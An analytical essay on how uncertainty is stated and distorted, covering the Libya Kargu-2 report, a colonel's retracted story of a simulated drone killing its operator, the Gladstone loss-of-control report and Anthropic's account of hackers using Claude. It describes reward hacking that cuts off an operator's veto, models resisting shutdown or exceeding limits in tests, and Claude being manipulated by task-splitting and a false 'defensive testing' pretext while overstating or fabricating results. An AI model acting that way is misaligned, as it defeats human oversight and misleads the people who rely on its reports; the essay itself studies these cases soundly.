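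The evidence on credibility does not consistently favour numbers or words. Some earlier research suggested that forecasters who use numbers keep more of their audience's trust. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found this only when a forecaster had given an event a low probability and turned out to be wrong. When such a forecast was right, words did better, and for high probabilities the format made no difference. They also found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers do the reverse. A busy minister may welcome the hint that "unlikely" means "leave it alone", but an analyst should not give it, because the right response to a 30 per cent chance depends on the consequences of acting and of waiting.

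On present evidence, a written assessment should give both words and numbers, since the combined form shared the advantage of numbers in Mandel and Irwin's experiment. It will not make the writer better calibrated, because readers will understand an overconfident "90 per cent" just as clearly as a sound one. Ho and colleagues also recommend the combined form when the evidence is too weak for numbers alone. They add that an analyst who knows more than usual can keep the standard word and narrow the range beside it, writing "very likely (90–95%)" where the scale allows 80 to 95%.

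## Two disputed reports of autonomous weapons: Libya in 2020 and the 2023 drone story

The experiments on words and numbers all began with a stated probability, but two well-known stories about autonomous weapons spread without one. In 2021 journalists reported, from a United Nations document, that a drone in Libya might have hunted down soldiers without a person's command. Nobody has publicly settled whether this happened as reported. Two years later an American colonel told a conference in London about a simulation in which a drone killed its operator, but that simulation never took place.

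### What the UN experts wrote

The UN Security Council banned arms deliveries to Libya in 2011, and a small panel of experts investigates violations. Its *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) is 548 pages long, and many of those pages are about ships, cargo flights and weapons. The report covers the period when Khalifa Haftar's forces tried to take Tripoli and then retreated before the Government of National Accord, which the UN backed and Turkey armed. The experts thought that Turkish technology had decided the campaign, and the dispute began with one paragraph about the retreat.

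The experts wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating troops "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and by other loitering munitions. A loitering munition circles over an area until it dives into a target and explodes. The Kargu-2, a small four-rotor model made by the Turkish company STM, can follow an operator's commands or steer itself by machine vision. The experts added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

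The UN panel on Libya did not write that a Kargu-2 had chosen and struck a target by itself. Its report attributes the attacks to remotely piloted aircraft or autonomous weapons, so the aircraft could have made all of them, and "remotely engaged" suits a weapon under remote control better than one acting alone. The statement about programming describes what the munitions could do without a data link, and leaves open whether anyone in Libya let them do it. The passage gives no date, place or number of dead for any such attack. The phrase "significant casualties" in the next paragraph refers to the air-defence missile systems protecting Haftar's troops.

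The sources are just as hard to identify. A footnote to the whole section lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank publications, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. The experts refer to an annex for the Kargu-2, but the passage itself does not show which source told them how the munitions had been programmed.

The UN panel did not qualify its startling claim about the Kargu-2's autonomy, although it stated how certain it was of other findings in the same report. It found that an air strike on a military academy had "almost certainly" broken the laws of war, and it rated one suspected arms shipment "highly probable". In the Kargu-2 paragraph itself, it wrote that a more ordinary Turkish drone, the Anka, was "probably" present. A table of arms deliveries apparently gives that identification a confidence level above 80 per cent,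 based on pictures of wreckage. (An American analyst would call that figure a likelihood.)

This is probably because autonomy made no difference to the task of the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. Delivering a Kargu-2 to Libya broke the embargo however its operators used it. In its table of violations, the Panel names Turkey as responsible and calls the weapon simply a "loitering munition".

### How the passage became a killing

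The UN issued the document in March 2021, but the wider press did not cover it until the end of May. The drone warfare analyst Zachary Kallenborn and the journalist David Hambling were the first to report on the passage, according to *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (29 May 2021) opened by stating that a drone "that can select and engage targets on its own attacked soldiers" in Libya. Most readers will infer that the drone selected those soldiers on its own, but strictly the sentence states only that it had that capability and that it attacked them. The next sentence began "If confirmed", and Axios added that it was unclear whether anyone had died, though it thought the experts had implied that someone had.

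This joining turned a possibility into an event. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* then changed "engaged" to "killed", but kept "may have". Military Africa (2021) dropped the hedge as well, and wrote that the drone had acted without human intervention and killed "a human target". The experts had written about convoys and retreating troops, and did not mention an individual victim in their account of the retreat.

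Some newspapers were more careful. The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) said that a drone which attacked soldiers "may have done so without human control". But a later article, Editorji's *This military drone with AI attacks enemies without operator's command*, repeated the stronger version, that a Kargu had reportedly attacked one soldier without any command. It relied on a Bulgarian military website that was quoting a UN document. The article was prompted by STM's claim that at least 20 countries were interested in buying the weapon.

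The word "first" was also doubtful, as James Vincent pointed out in The Verge. Rešlová reprints his article in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for the Red Cross's online casebook. Israel developed the Harpy in the 1980s to circle for hours and dive onto any radar it detects, and its maker calls it an autonomous weapon. On a broad enough definition, a landmine would also qualify. The UN experts' table lists a Harpy among the weapons that reached the Tripoli government's forces in 2020, but the Harpy made no comparable headlines.

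Kallenborn answered that the Kargu-2 deserved the attention because of how it finds targets. A Harpy looks for radar signals, so it will not target a child walking down a street, but the Kargu-2's image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier. That is a good reason to worry about the Kargu-2 whether or not anyone used its autonomous mode in Libya.

### What the manufacturer and the specialists replied

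STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the Kargu-2 had attacked by itself. He told Nikkei Asia, in remarks the EurAsian Times repeated, that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack until the last moment. Unnamed Turkish military sources quoted in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) confirmed that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2s several times, but said the munitions flew autonomously only as far as the target area, where operators on the ground decided whether to strike.

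İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied the story. But TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field." STM's publicity had also advertised the capability, describing on-board machine learning for use against vehicles and people.

These denials deserve limited weight, because the UN had just accused Turkey of breaking an embargo, and everyone who spoke was Turkish and either made the weapon or was responsible for its use. Still, the denials are consistent with everything in the passage except, perhaps, the sentence about programming. Both sides accept that Kargu-2s were in Libya and that such a weapon could attack without an operator's approval, so the remaining dispute is about which mode the operators chose.

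Specialists could not settle that from the text. Kallenborn told The Verge that the experts "heavily" implied an autonomous attack. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, said it was sensible to say the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "But we don't necessarily know if it was." He also noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it harder to attribute any death to one weapon. Sherman Kent's colleagues had similarly disagreed about "a serious possibility", even though they had written the phrase themselves. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US Army's academy at West Point, described a "possible use" of such weapons and noted that the experts had not said for certain that people died.

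More wreckage would probably not show whether the weapon was used autonomously. As Kallenborn put it, a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually", since the difference is in the software settings. An investigator would need the munition's logs, its operator's testimony or a recording of the control link, and the people who have such evidence have little reason to share it. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya complained that Turkey had not given it detailed answers even about shipping.

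### Whether better wording would have helped

Suppose that the experts knew no more than they published. They could then have written:

Turkey supplied Kargu-2 munitions, which can attack without a link to an operator. We do not know whether anyone used them that way in Libya or whether they killed anyone.

If a good source had told them of autonomous attacks, they could have written "probably" and, in a separate sentence, stated their confidence and the reason for it. Either version would have made it much harder for a journalist to attribute a claim of a robot killing to the UN. Neither would have prevented every exaggeration, because doubts stated in one document can be left out of the next. The CIA's public paper on Iraq, for example, omitted doubts that the classified text had contained.

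Stating what was unknown would have helped readers more than a word for likelihood. Most of the early articles hedged, usually with "may have", but "may" can mean a 5 per cent chance or a 90 per cent chance, and it did not show which part of the story was in doubt. Even a careful reader of the Live Science headline could not have known that the claims about the deaths, the autonomy and the identity of the weapon were based on quite different evidence.

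### How diplomats and lawyers used the Libyan story

Diplomats saw the passage before the press did, because the Security Council's sanctions committee on Libya considered the document on 5 March 2021. UN governments were also discussing rules for autonomous weapons that year, and the story gave campaigners an example. UNIDIR's commentary used the story to argue that governments should stop putting off the question of definitions. It opened, "The age of autonomous warfare has arrived. Or so it would seem." The second sentence is a fair hedge, but the title had already called the event "Libya's UAV Strike" and said it should galvanise efforts.

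In August 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross urged government experts at the UN weapons talks to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It argued that users of autonomous weapons do not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. It also acknowledged that militaries at the time used them mostly against certain military objects, away from civilians and under close supervision. The long extract from its statement that Rešlová reprints does not mention Libya. Basing the case on how the weapons work was safer, because proof that an operator in Libya had triggered the strike would not undermine it.

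Rešlová hedges the claim that an autonomous weapon was deployed, but not the claim that it targeted people. The weapon "might have been deployed", she writes in her introduction to the case, "where it targeted fleeing fighters". *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), a paper that warns strongly against such weapons, says only that the Kargu-2 "was deployed on battlefields in Libya", a claim the Turkish sources accept.

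### The colonel's story

On 23 and 24 May 2023 the Royal Aeronautical Society held a summit on air and space combat at its London headquarters, with about 70 speakers and more than 200 delegates. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, who worked on flight tests of robot F-16 fighters, spoke there. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023), a long article by two of the society's editors, summarised his talk near the end, under a heading about whether Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, was already here.

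By their account, an AI-controlled drone in "one simulated test" had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites. When the operator refused permission, the drone could not earn those points, so, in Hamilton's words, "It killed the operator." The trainers then took points away for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to call off its attacks.

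Bloggers and journalists found the article about a week later. Willison (2023) quoted the passage on his technology blog on 1 June. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* and PC Gamer's *US Air Force AI drone simulation ended with the drone going rogue* both reported the scenario as a test. By 2 June an Instagram video was claiming that a drone in training "had a mind of its own", according to PolitiFact's fact-check *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023).

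Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek denied the story, saying in Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'* (2023) that the department "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations". Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* quotes a notice that the society added to its article on 2 June. In it, Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Full Fact could not find out exactly where it came from.

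An organisation's denial of an embarrassing story is weak evidence by itself that the story is false, but Hamilton was the only source for the test, and no evidence for it remained after he withdrew his account.

The correction spread less widely than the story. Willison added an update to his post, and the website Vice rewrote its article around Hamilton's retraction. The address of Vice's page still contains the original wording, *AI-controlled drone goes rogue, kills human operator in USAF simulated test*. Copies of the society's article that readers saved before 2 June still describe a simulated test.

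### A scenario told as a result

In the Libyan case, readers treated a possibility as something that had happened. In the drone story, the speaker did so himself, if the society's editors quoted him correctly. He said "We were training it in simulation," using the first person and the past tense, as an officer in charge of testing would when reporting a test. The journalists who repeated him added sensational headlines but did not invent the central claim. They were at fault for publishing before asking the Air Force, which could have told them the truth within a day.

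Hamilton's account lacked a word such as "suppose" to show that the test was imaginary. A word for likelihood, such as "probably", would not have prevented the mistake, because listeners would still have thought that the test was real. A confidence level would not have helped listeners who did not know that there was no evidence at all either. The American analysts' directive requires them to separate evidence from assumption, and that is the rule that would have caught the mistake.

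A listener can similarly check whether an account includes the date of the test, the software used, the number of runs and how many ended badly. Somebody who has run a test can normally give these details, but the published account of Hamilton's drone contained none of them. It had a neat plot in which the trainers fixed the first problem and the drone then found a way round the fix. Real experiments sometimes go like that, but people also build teaching examples that way.

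Teachers and officers need such examples, and Hamilton's correction shows how to use one honestly. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces a fuller text of the correction, in which he called the case "hypothetical". He said that it illustrated "the real-world challenges posed by AI-powered capability" and that it explained why the Air Force was committed to developing AI ethically. An official spokesman could repeat that statement publicly without misleading anyone.

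### What Hamilton got right

Hamilton also said that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment "to realise that this is a plausible outcome". The reasoning is sound, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose that a drone's software gets one point for each missile site it destroys, and that the operator forbids three of ten strikes. The software earns seven points if it obeys, but ten if it kills the operator and then destroys every site. If the designers deduct five points for killing the operator, that plan earns only five, and obeying becomes the better choice. But the software can still earn ten by destroying the communication tower, which carries no penalty, and then destroying every site.

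The software in this example maximises the score its designers wrote down, which differs from what they wanted. It can do this without malice or a wish to be free. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking, and had seen it in real software long before Hamilton spoke. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

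A better scoring rule would give points only for strikes that the operator has approved, so the drone would gain nothing by cutting the link. It might still gain points by making a forbidden target look like a permitted one, so that the operator approves the strike. Designers find it hard to write a rule without such loopholes.

The thought experiment cannot show how often any of this would happen. Software that learns by trial and error has to find a trick by chance before it can learn to repeat it. The drone in Hamilton's story could have found this one only if the simulation's designers had included the operator and the tower as objects it could attack, and many designers would have no reason to include either. Hamilton was wrong to suggest that nobody needed a test, because only a test can establish a given drone's propensity to find the trick.

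Real systems have since gone outside the limits of their tests. In July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

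## The 2024 Gladstone report to the US State Department

Nine months after Colonel Hamilton withdrew his story about the drone, Gladstone AI, a four-person contractor, warned the US State Department that future AI systems might escape human control. It recommended that the government license the most powerful AI models and outlaw the training of any model above a set size. Gladstone had talked to more than 200 people but had little except theory to support its warning about control.

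### From briefings to a contract

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris were running an AI company when OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020. They concluded from it that AI would improve quickly as companies built larger models, and they left to study the risks. They told VentureBeat that they spent the next year doing research with laboratory staff and briefing senior defence and security leaders in the United States, Canada and Britain. A year before ChatGPT came out, they were teaching senior American officials how people might turn future AI into a weapon or lose control of it.

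Those officials were receptive. Jeremie Harris recalled that before ChatGPT's release, he and his brother could relay safety researchers' reports to "basically any policymaker" and get a serious hearing. In a Gladstone AI press release, a former Department of Homeland Security adviser credits the team with preparing the department's leaders "long before anyone was paying attention".

Finding an official responsible for the problem was harder. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, many officials agreed that the risks were significant but thought another department should deal with them. In late 2021 the brothers found the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams deal with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who had founded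 Gladstone with the brothers, briefed the bureau. In October 2022 it invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract.

The bureau was therefore paying for a risk assessment from the people who had alerted it to the risk. Few others knew the subject as well, and the arrangement is not evidence of bad faith, but it made a reassuring answer unlikely. *On the Gladstone Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2024) quotes the thread in which Edouard Harris announced the findings. Harris wrote that the team had started with "concerns, but no preconceptions" and had looked for reasons to change its mind. By then, he and his brother had left a company because of those concerns.

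Gladstone delivered the 247-page report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), on 26 February 2024 and published it on 11 March. The report sets out an "action plan" against two dangers. One is weaponisation, such as using AI to design a biological attack. The other is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The title refers to the principle of using several overlapping safeguards so that no single failure is disastrous.

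### Two hundred conversations

Over thirteen months the authors spoke to officials from three governments, security experts, cloud computing companies, safety organisations, and staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. In GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris said of the selection, "We knew who the field's key contributors were", and added that they had already spoken to many of them. He said they also sought out sceptics and asked the government's weapons experts to look for faults in the analysis. This is a sensible way to find informed people, but it cannot show how common any opinion is among laboratory staff.

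Many of the researchers spoke on condition of anonymity. Jeremie Harris said they expected to lose their influence at work if they went public. According to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, one person described a "lax approach to safety" at an unnamed laboratory, and another thought their employer could not contain the system it expected to build soon. An expert with "direct knowledge" of one laboratory believed it was adjusting its models to pass safety tests. In another account, a laboratory tested improved agents with no monitoring, although it did not understand their abilities well. An investigator could check such claims against company records, but Gladstone did not name the companies.

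Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, mostly shared Gladstone's view of the danger but thought its evidence should not persuade an informed sceptic. He found that Gladstone had quoted three of about 200 interviewees on whether laboratories were prepared for a loss of control. A sceptic could reasonably assume that these were the three most worried. Mowshowitz asked instead for statistics, such as the percentage of interviewees who thought their own laboratory unprepared. The interviewees were hand-picked, but that figure would still have shown whether the three were typical of them.

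The only probabilities came from "a handful" of researchers at leading laboratories, whom Gladstone asked in December 2023 about the danger in the coming year. Their answers ranged from 4 to 20 per cent. Gladstone warned that the estimates were informal and probably subject to significant bias. Egan reports in *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene* that the question was how likely it was that an AI incident could lead to "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. Edouard Harris's thread describes it as the chance that "we end up on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome" during the year. The two questions are quite different, because the world could start down such a path without anyone noticing. Mowshowitz wondered whether an election swung by AI would count as global and irreversible.

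No AI catastrophe happened in 2024, but that is only weak evidence against the estimates. Suppose an official had thought the risk for the year was equally likely to be 20 per cent or zero. After a year without a catastrophe, the official should still give the 20 per cent figure a 44 per cent chance of being right (0.8 divided by 1.8). If the question was about being on a path to catastrophe, nobody can score the answers yet.

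### Why a system might resist its makers

Gladstone's argument about loss of control follows the same logic as Hamilton's drone story. Developers train a system towards a goal, but they cannot be sure that it has learned the goal they intended. A more capable system finds more effective plans. For most goals, those plans include gaining resources or influence and staying switched on, because a system cannot pursue its goal once someone turns it off. Unless the developers find countermeasures, a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal may resist correction. Gladstone expected the main danger to come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that outperforms people in every economically and strategically relevant field.

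This is a reason to worry, but it does not show how much to worry. Harris and colleagues cite, among other works, a 2019 mathematical paper by Alexander Turner and others about "optimal policies", which are ideal rules for reaching a goal. A trained model may be far from ideal, or may not pursue any one goal consistently. According to Mowshowitz, Gladstone accepted that the degree of risk was uncertain and that it had to rely on theory because there was no direct evidence either way.

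Some of the report's argument rests on measurements. By early 2024, researchers had tracked how much computing power companies used and how efficiently they used it, and had shown that people with a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, could cheaply remove its safeguards. Gladstone's claims about poor security and careless management came from insiders. Its claims about uncontrollable AGI, and about attacks that no existing system could fully carry out, were extrapolations. The executive summary presents the measurements, insider claims and extrapolations in much the same tone, as Sherman Kent's briefing did with the airfield and the guess about its runway.

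### "Extinction-level"

The American standards for intelligence analysts do not bind contractors such as Gladstone, and the report's executive summary gives neither a likelihood nor a confidence level for its main warnings. Harris and colleagues wrote on page 3 of a "clear and urgent need" for the government to intervene, and on page 11 that "the timescale and degree of risk are highly uncertain". Both can be true, since an uncertain danger may need a quick response, but a hurried official might read only the first statement. In the full text, they added that there was "reason to believe" that advanced systems built with current techniques "may be uncontrollable", which is as vague as the "may" in the headlines about Libya.

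TIME's article, the first on the report, stated that AI "could, in the worst case," cause an "extinction-level threat to the human species". Its headline left out "in the worst case". Egan, writing for CNN, kept the qualification but introduced the claim with "flatly states". The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, dropped the qualification in a post that Common Dreams reproduced, writing that the report had "identified" risks including an extinction-level threat. Fox Business used the headline *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans*. Gladstone, by contrast, raised extinction in a footnote to the executive summary, as the most extreme of the events it called catastrophic.

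Edouard Harris, one of the report's authors, contributed to the alarm by summing up the findings in his thread as "Things are worse than we thought. And nobody's in control." David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, was more measured in TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), seeing "a lot of hype" but also "a lot of real-world threats".

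The report's first page carried a disclaimer that the authors' views "do not reflect the views" of the State Department or the US government, and an official repeated the point to CNN. Headlines that called the report "government-commissioned" were accurate, but readers could easily take them to mean that the government endorsed it. beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI* quotes Gladstone's own publicity, which began with the statement that the department had commissioned the "first-ever assessment" of these risks. The White House responded by pointing to President Biden's existing executive order on AI. The department did not answer when TIME asked whether the bureau had decided to monitor AI.

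### The limits on training

Some of Gladstone's recommendations were modest, such as an observatory to track AI development, courses for officials, a list of warning signs, contingency plans and more money for safety research. Gladstone also proposed an agency to license advanced models, a legal limit on the computing power used to train them, tighter controls on chip exports and, eventually, an international body to verify compliance. It recommended that authorities "urgently" consider whether to outlaw publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with prison sentences for offenders.

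The limit on computing power caused the most argument. In Gladstone's worked example, controls began at 10²³ arithmetic operations in training and tightened at 10²⁴. Gladstone classed models above 10²⁵ as too risky to develop for the time being. Mowshowitz cites an estimate that OpenAI had used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which was already on sale, so the example would have outlawed a new model trained with that much computing power. He thought the lowest realistic limit for a ban was 10²⁷, a hundred times Gladstone's figure. Edouard Harris replied that the figures were "solely examples" of how a regulator could work out consistent limits. Mowshowitz answered that people would treat them as proposals anyway.

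Gladstone based its example on a "breakout timeline", the time that somebody starting from scratch would need to match the best existing system. It chose 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. Carrying out 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 18 months requires roughly 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, the rated speed of about 450 Nvidia H100 chips. Real chips run well below their rated speed, so the true number might be a thousand or more. Regulators would therefore have had to stop anyone from secretly using even a few thousand chips, which many companies could afford.

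Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the ban without some outside shock. At the time, the government used computing power to decide which companies had to report to it, not which models to forbid. Mowshowitz objected that a limit low enough to cover existing models needed much stronger evidence. Egan reports that Gladstone acknowledged regulation could "prove harmful" if the technology developed more slowly than expected.

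The objection holds for the ban on training models the size of GPT-4, which made sense only if Gladstone's fears were largely correct. It is much weaker against the modest measures. An observatory would have been useful even if most of those fears were mistaken, because it would have helped the government find that out.

### "Russian roulette"

Gladstone replied that waiting for proof could leave no time to act. Its report warned that AI was developing so fast that events could overtake ordinary policymaking. Nobody can recall a model after its developer has published the weights, and if it proves dangerous, Edouard Harris said, "all you can do is just take the damage". Safety tests before release can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot confirm that a model has none. Harris compared the laboratories' record so far to surviving one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette and pulling it again.

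The comparison is fair in one respect, since the safety of one model is weak evidence about a more capable successor. But people who play Russian roulette know that the gun is loaded, while Gladstone's critics doubted that the danger existed. The reply is a reason to act before there is proof, but it does not show how strict the action should be, since it would support a limit of 10²⁸ operations just as well as one of 10²³.

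### What became of the plan

Congress did not adopt the ban. Beall had left Gladstone to found a political fund whose goal was to pass AI safety legislation by the end of 2024. He launched it the day the report came out, but Congress passed no such law that year. A later background paper from the California State Assembly described federal efforts to regulate AI as continuing "to be dismantled". Gladstone continued to brief Congress, and the brothers wrote a further study, *America's Superintelligence Project*.

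By June 2026 the companies were proposing federal rules themselves. OpenAI published a plan, and eight days later Anthropic suggested government testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI was far more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure danger or who would assess it. Most of what such a system would need did not yet exist.

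### The warnings in 2026

Later evidence strongly supports Gladstone's account of worried insiders. OECD's *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight* (2024) records that current and former OpenAI staff made similar complaints publicly within three months of the report. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading laboratories signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Many insiders clearly shared the concerns of Gladstone's anonymous witnesses, though this does not prove that they are right about the danger.

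Some evidence now supports the theory of loss of control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models, had begun to find models resisting shutdown in experiments. He counted this among several risks that had once been only theoretical. Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions, some of which caused real harm, by their models during hacking tests. These cases show that models sometimes exceed their instructions, but they fall well short of the uncontrollable AGI that Gladstone described, because the companies could still stop the training.

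No one has yet tested whether the companies could stop a much more capable system. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that outside reviewers who graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute found their precautions inadequate for stopping one. The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action and promoted Gladstone's findings in 2024.

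Gladstone had also warned that attempts to steal models from the laboratories were "likely to succeed" without government help, "if they have not already". Nevo later found in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the leading companies' public commitments did not amount to a plan for robust security. This finding supports the claim that the laboratories were vulnerable, but not the suggestion that thieves had already succeeded. Mowshowitz noted in March 2024 that nobody had reported a stolen model, though a competent spy would keep the theft secret.

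Gladstone set its example limits too low for the danger it had in mind. Companies have since trained and sold models far more capable than GPT-4, without a catastrophe of the kind Gladstone feared. Developers have also continued to publish weights, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes open models as rapidly closing the gap with closed ones. Gladstone was right that nobody can take back a model once its weights are published.

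## Anthropic's 2025 report of an AI-run espionage campaign

Gladstone based its warning about loss of control mostly on theory and anonymous interviews, while Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, had records of an event on its own service. In November 2025 it announced that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to break into companies and government agencies, and that the AI had done most of the work. Within two weeks a congressional committee asked the company's chief executive to testify. Anthropic did not publish the records, so most officials had to rely on the company's description of them to judge its claims.

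### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is a 13-page account of an operation by a group the company named GTG-1002. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and spent the next ten days tracing it and banning accounts. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's investigation "validated a handful of successful intrusions".

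Human operators chose the targets and built a system that gave the work to many copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. The system divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own, and the operators told Claude it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive tests. Claude then searched networks for weaknesses, used them to get in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. A person had to approve the main steps, such as moving from searching a network to attacking it. In a shorter web summary with the same title, Anthropic estimated that each hacking campaign involved "perhaps 4-6" of these decisions.

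Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The company believed the campaign was "the first documented case of a cyberattack largely executed without human intervention at scale".

### What Anthropic could see

A company that runs an AI model can record its customers' instructions, the model's replies, and the time and account for each exchange. Anthropic acknowledged that it had "visibility" only into the use of Claude. It could not see what the operators did on their own computers, and it would not have known if they were also using another company's model. It wrote that "evidence suggests" the group later handed its access to other teams, but did not describe the evidence.

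Such records are good evidence that somebody used Claude to attack many networks, but weaker evidence that the attacks worked, because Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic described this as a problem for the hackers, who had to check every result, and as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

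It is also a problem for investigators, because much of the record is Claude's own account of what it was doing. If Claude writes that it has entered a database, the log proves only that Claude wrote this. Anthropic's investigators also used Claude "extensively" to analyse the data, and the company did not explain how they checked the analysis. The word "validated" suggests that they confirmed the handful of intrusions in some other way, perhaps with the victims, but Anthropic did not say how.

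The trade publication SC Media took the report's "handful" of successes to mean three to five of the 30 targets, or roughly 10 to 17 per cent. It suggested that either the targets had good defences or the method had serious limits. Nobody can tell which without knowing how often human hackers succeed against similar targets. Even three successes may satisfy a spy, especially if the 27 failures used few resources.

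### How Anthropic reached 80 to 90 per cent

Anthropic wrote that its analysis of "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns" confirmed the percentage. It did not publish the figures behind the analysis or define a unit of work. If Claude scans nine computers and a person then decides which one to attack, Claude has carried out 90 per cent of the actions even though the person made the only important decision.

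Anthropic described two stages of the operation in detail. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Claude therefore accounted for between 86 and 99 per cent of the working time in these stages, which overlaps with the published range but mostly lies above it. Anthropic may have measured something other than time, or included human work outside these two stages.

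The company also changed what the percentage referred to, from a share of "tactical" work in the full report to a share of "the campaign" in the web summary. Tactical work excludes choosing the targets and probably also building the attack system. The hackers may have spent months on preparations that Anthropic never saw, so the evidence supports only the full report's narrower claim.

Anthropic relied partly on speed to show that the AI had worked by itself, writing in its full report that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model". The web summary at first described "thousands of requests per second", which the company corrected the next day to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". A few requests a second is still faster than anyone can type, so the corrected figure supports the claim that the attack was automated. But if the hackers were working on all 30 targets at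 once, three requests a second would be only one every ten seconds for each target. An ordinary script can also send several requests a second, so the tempo cannot show how much a person had decided in advance.

An official could safely repeat that Claude carried out most of the hands-on steps in the attacks Anthropic observed, but the percentage is a rough estimate. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps, so this was not one of the fully automated, end-to-end attacks that Britain's NCSC had judged unlikely up to 2027.

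Anthropic's claim that the campaign was the first of its kind also needs care, because a company that sees only its own model cannot know whether somebody had already done the same with another one. The word "documented" makes the claim easier to defend, but limits it to published cases. Anthropic also went beyond its evidence when it wrote that less experienced groups "can now potentially" mount large attacks of this kind, since it described GTG-1002 as well resourced and professionally coordinated.

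### "High confidence" from a company

In the full report, Anthropic stated as fact that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. In the web summary, it wrote that it made this assessment "with high confidence". It did not explain why in either document.

Intelligence agencies use "high confidence" to rate the evidence behind a judgement. Their rules do not bind a company, and Anthropic published none of its own, so its "high" might be equivalent to an agency's "moderate". Anthropic also gave no likelihood, so readers supplied one. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that the Chinese government had "highly likely" funded the group. Hamid went further in *Anthropic flags first documented China‑backed AI‑orchestrated espionage*, writing that the company was convinced "without the shadow of a doubt".

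The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) noted that Anthropic had not disclosed how it identified the hackers or which organisations they had targeted. The newspaper's headline described the claim as "refuted by China", but The Express Tribune reported that Beijing had only denied involvement.

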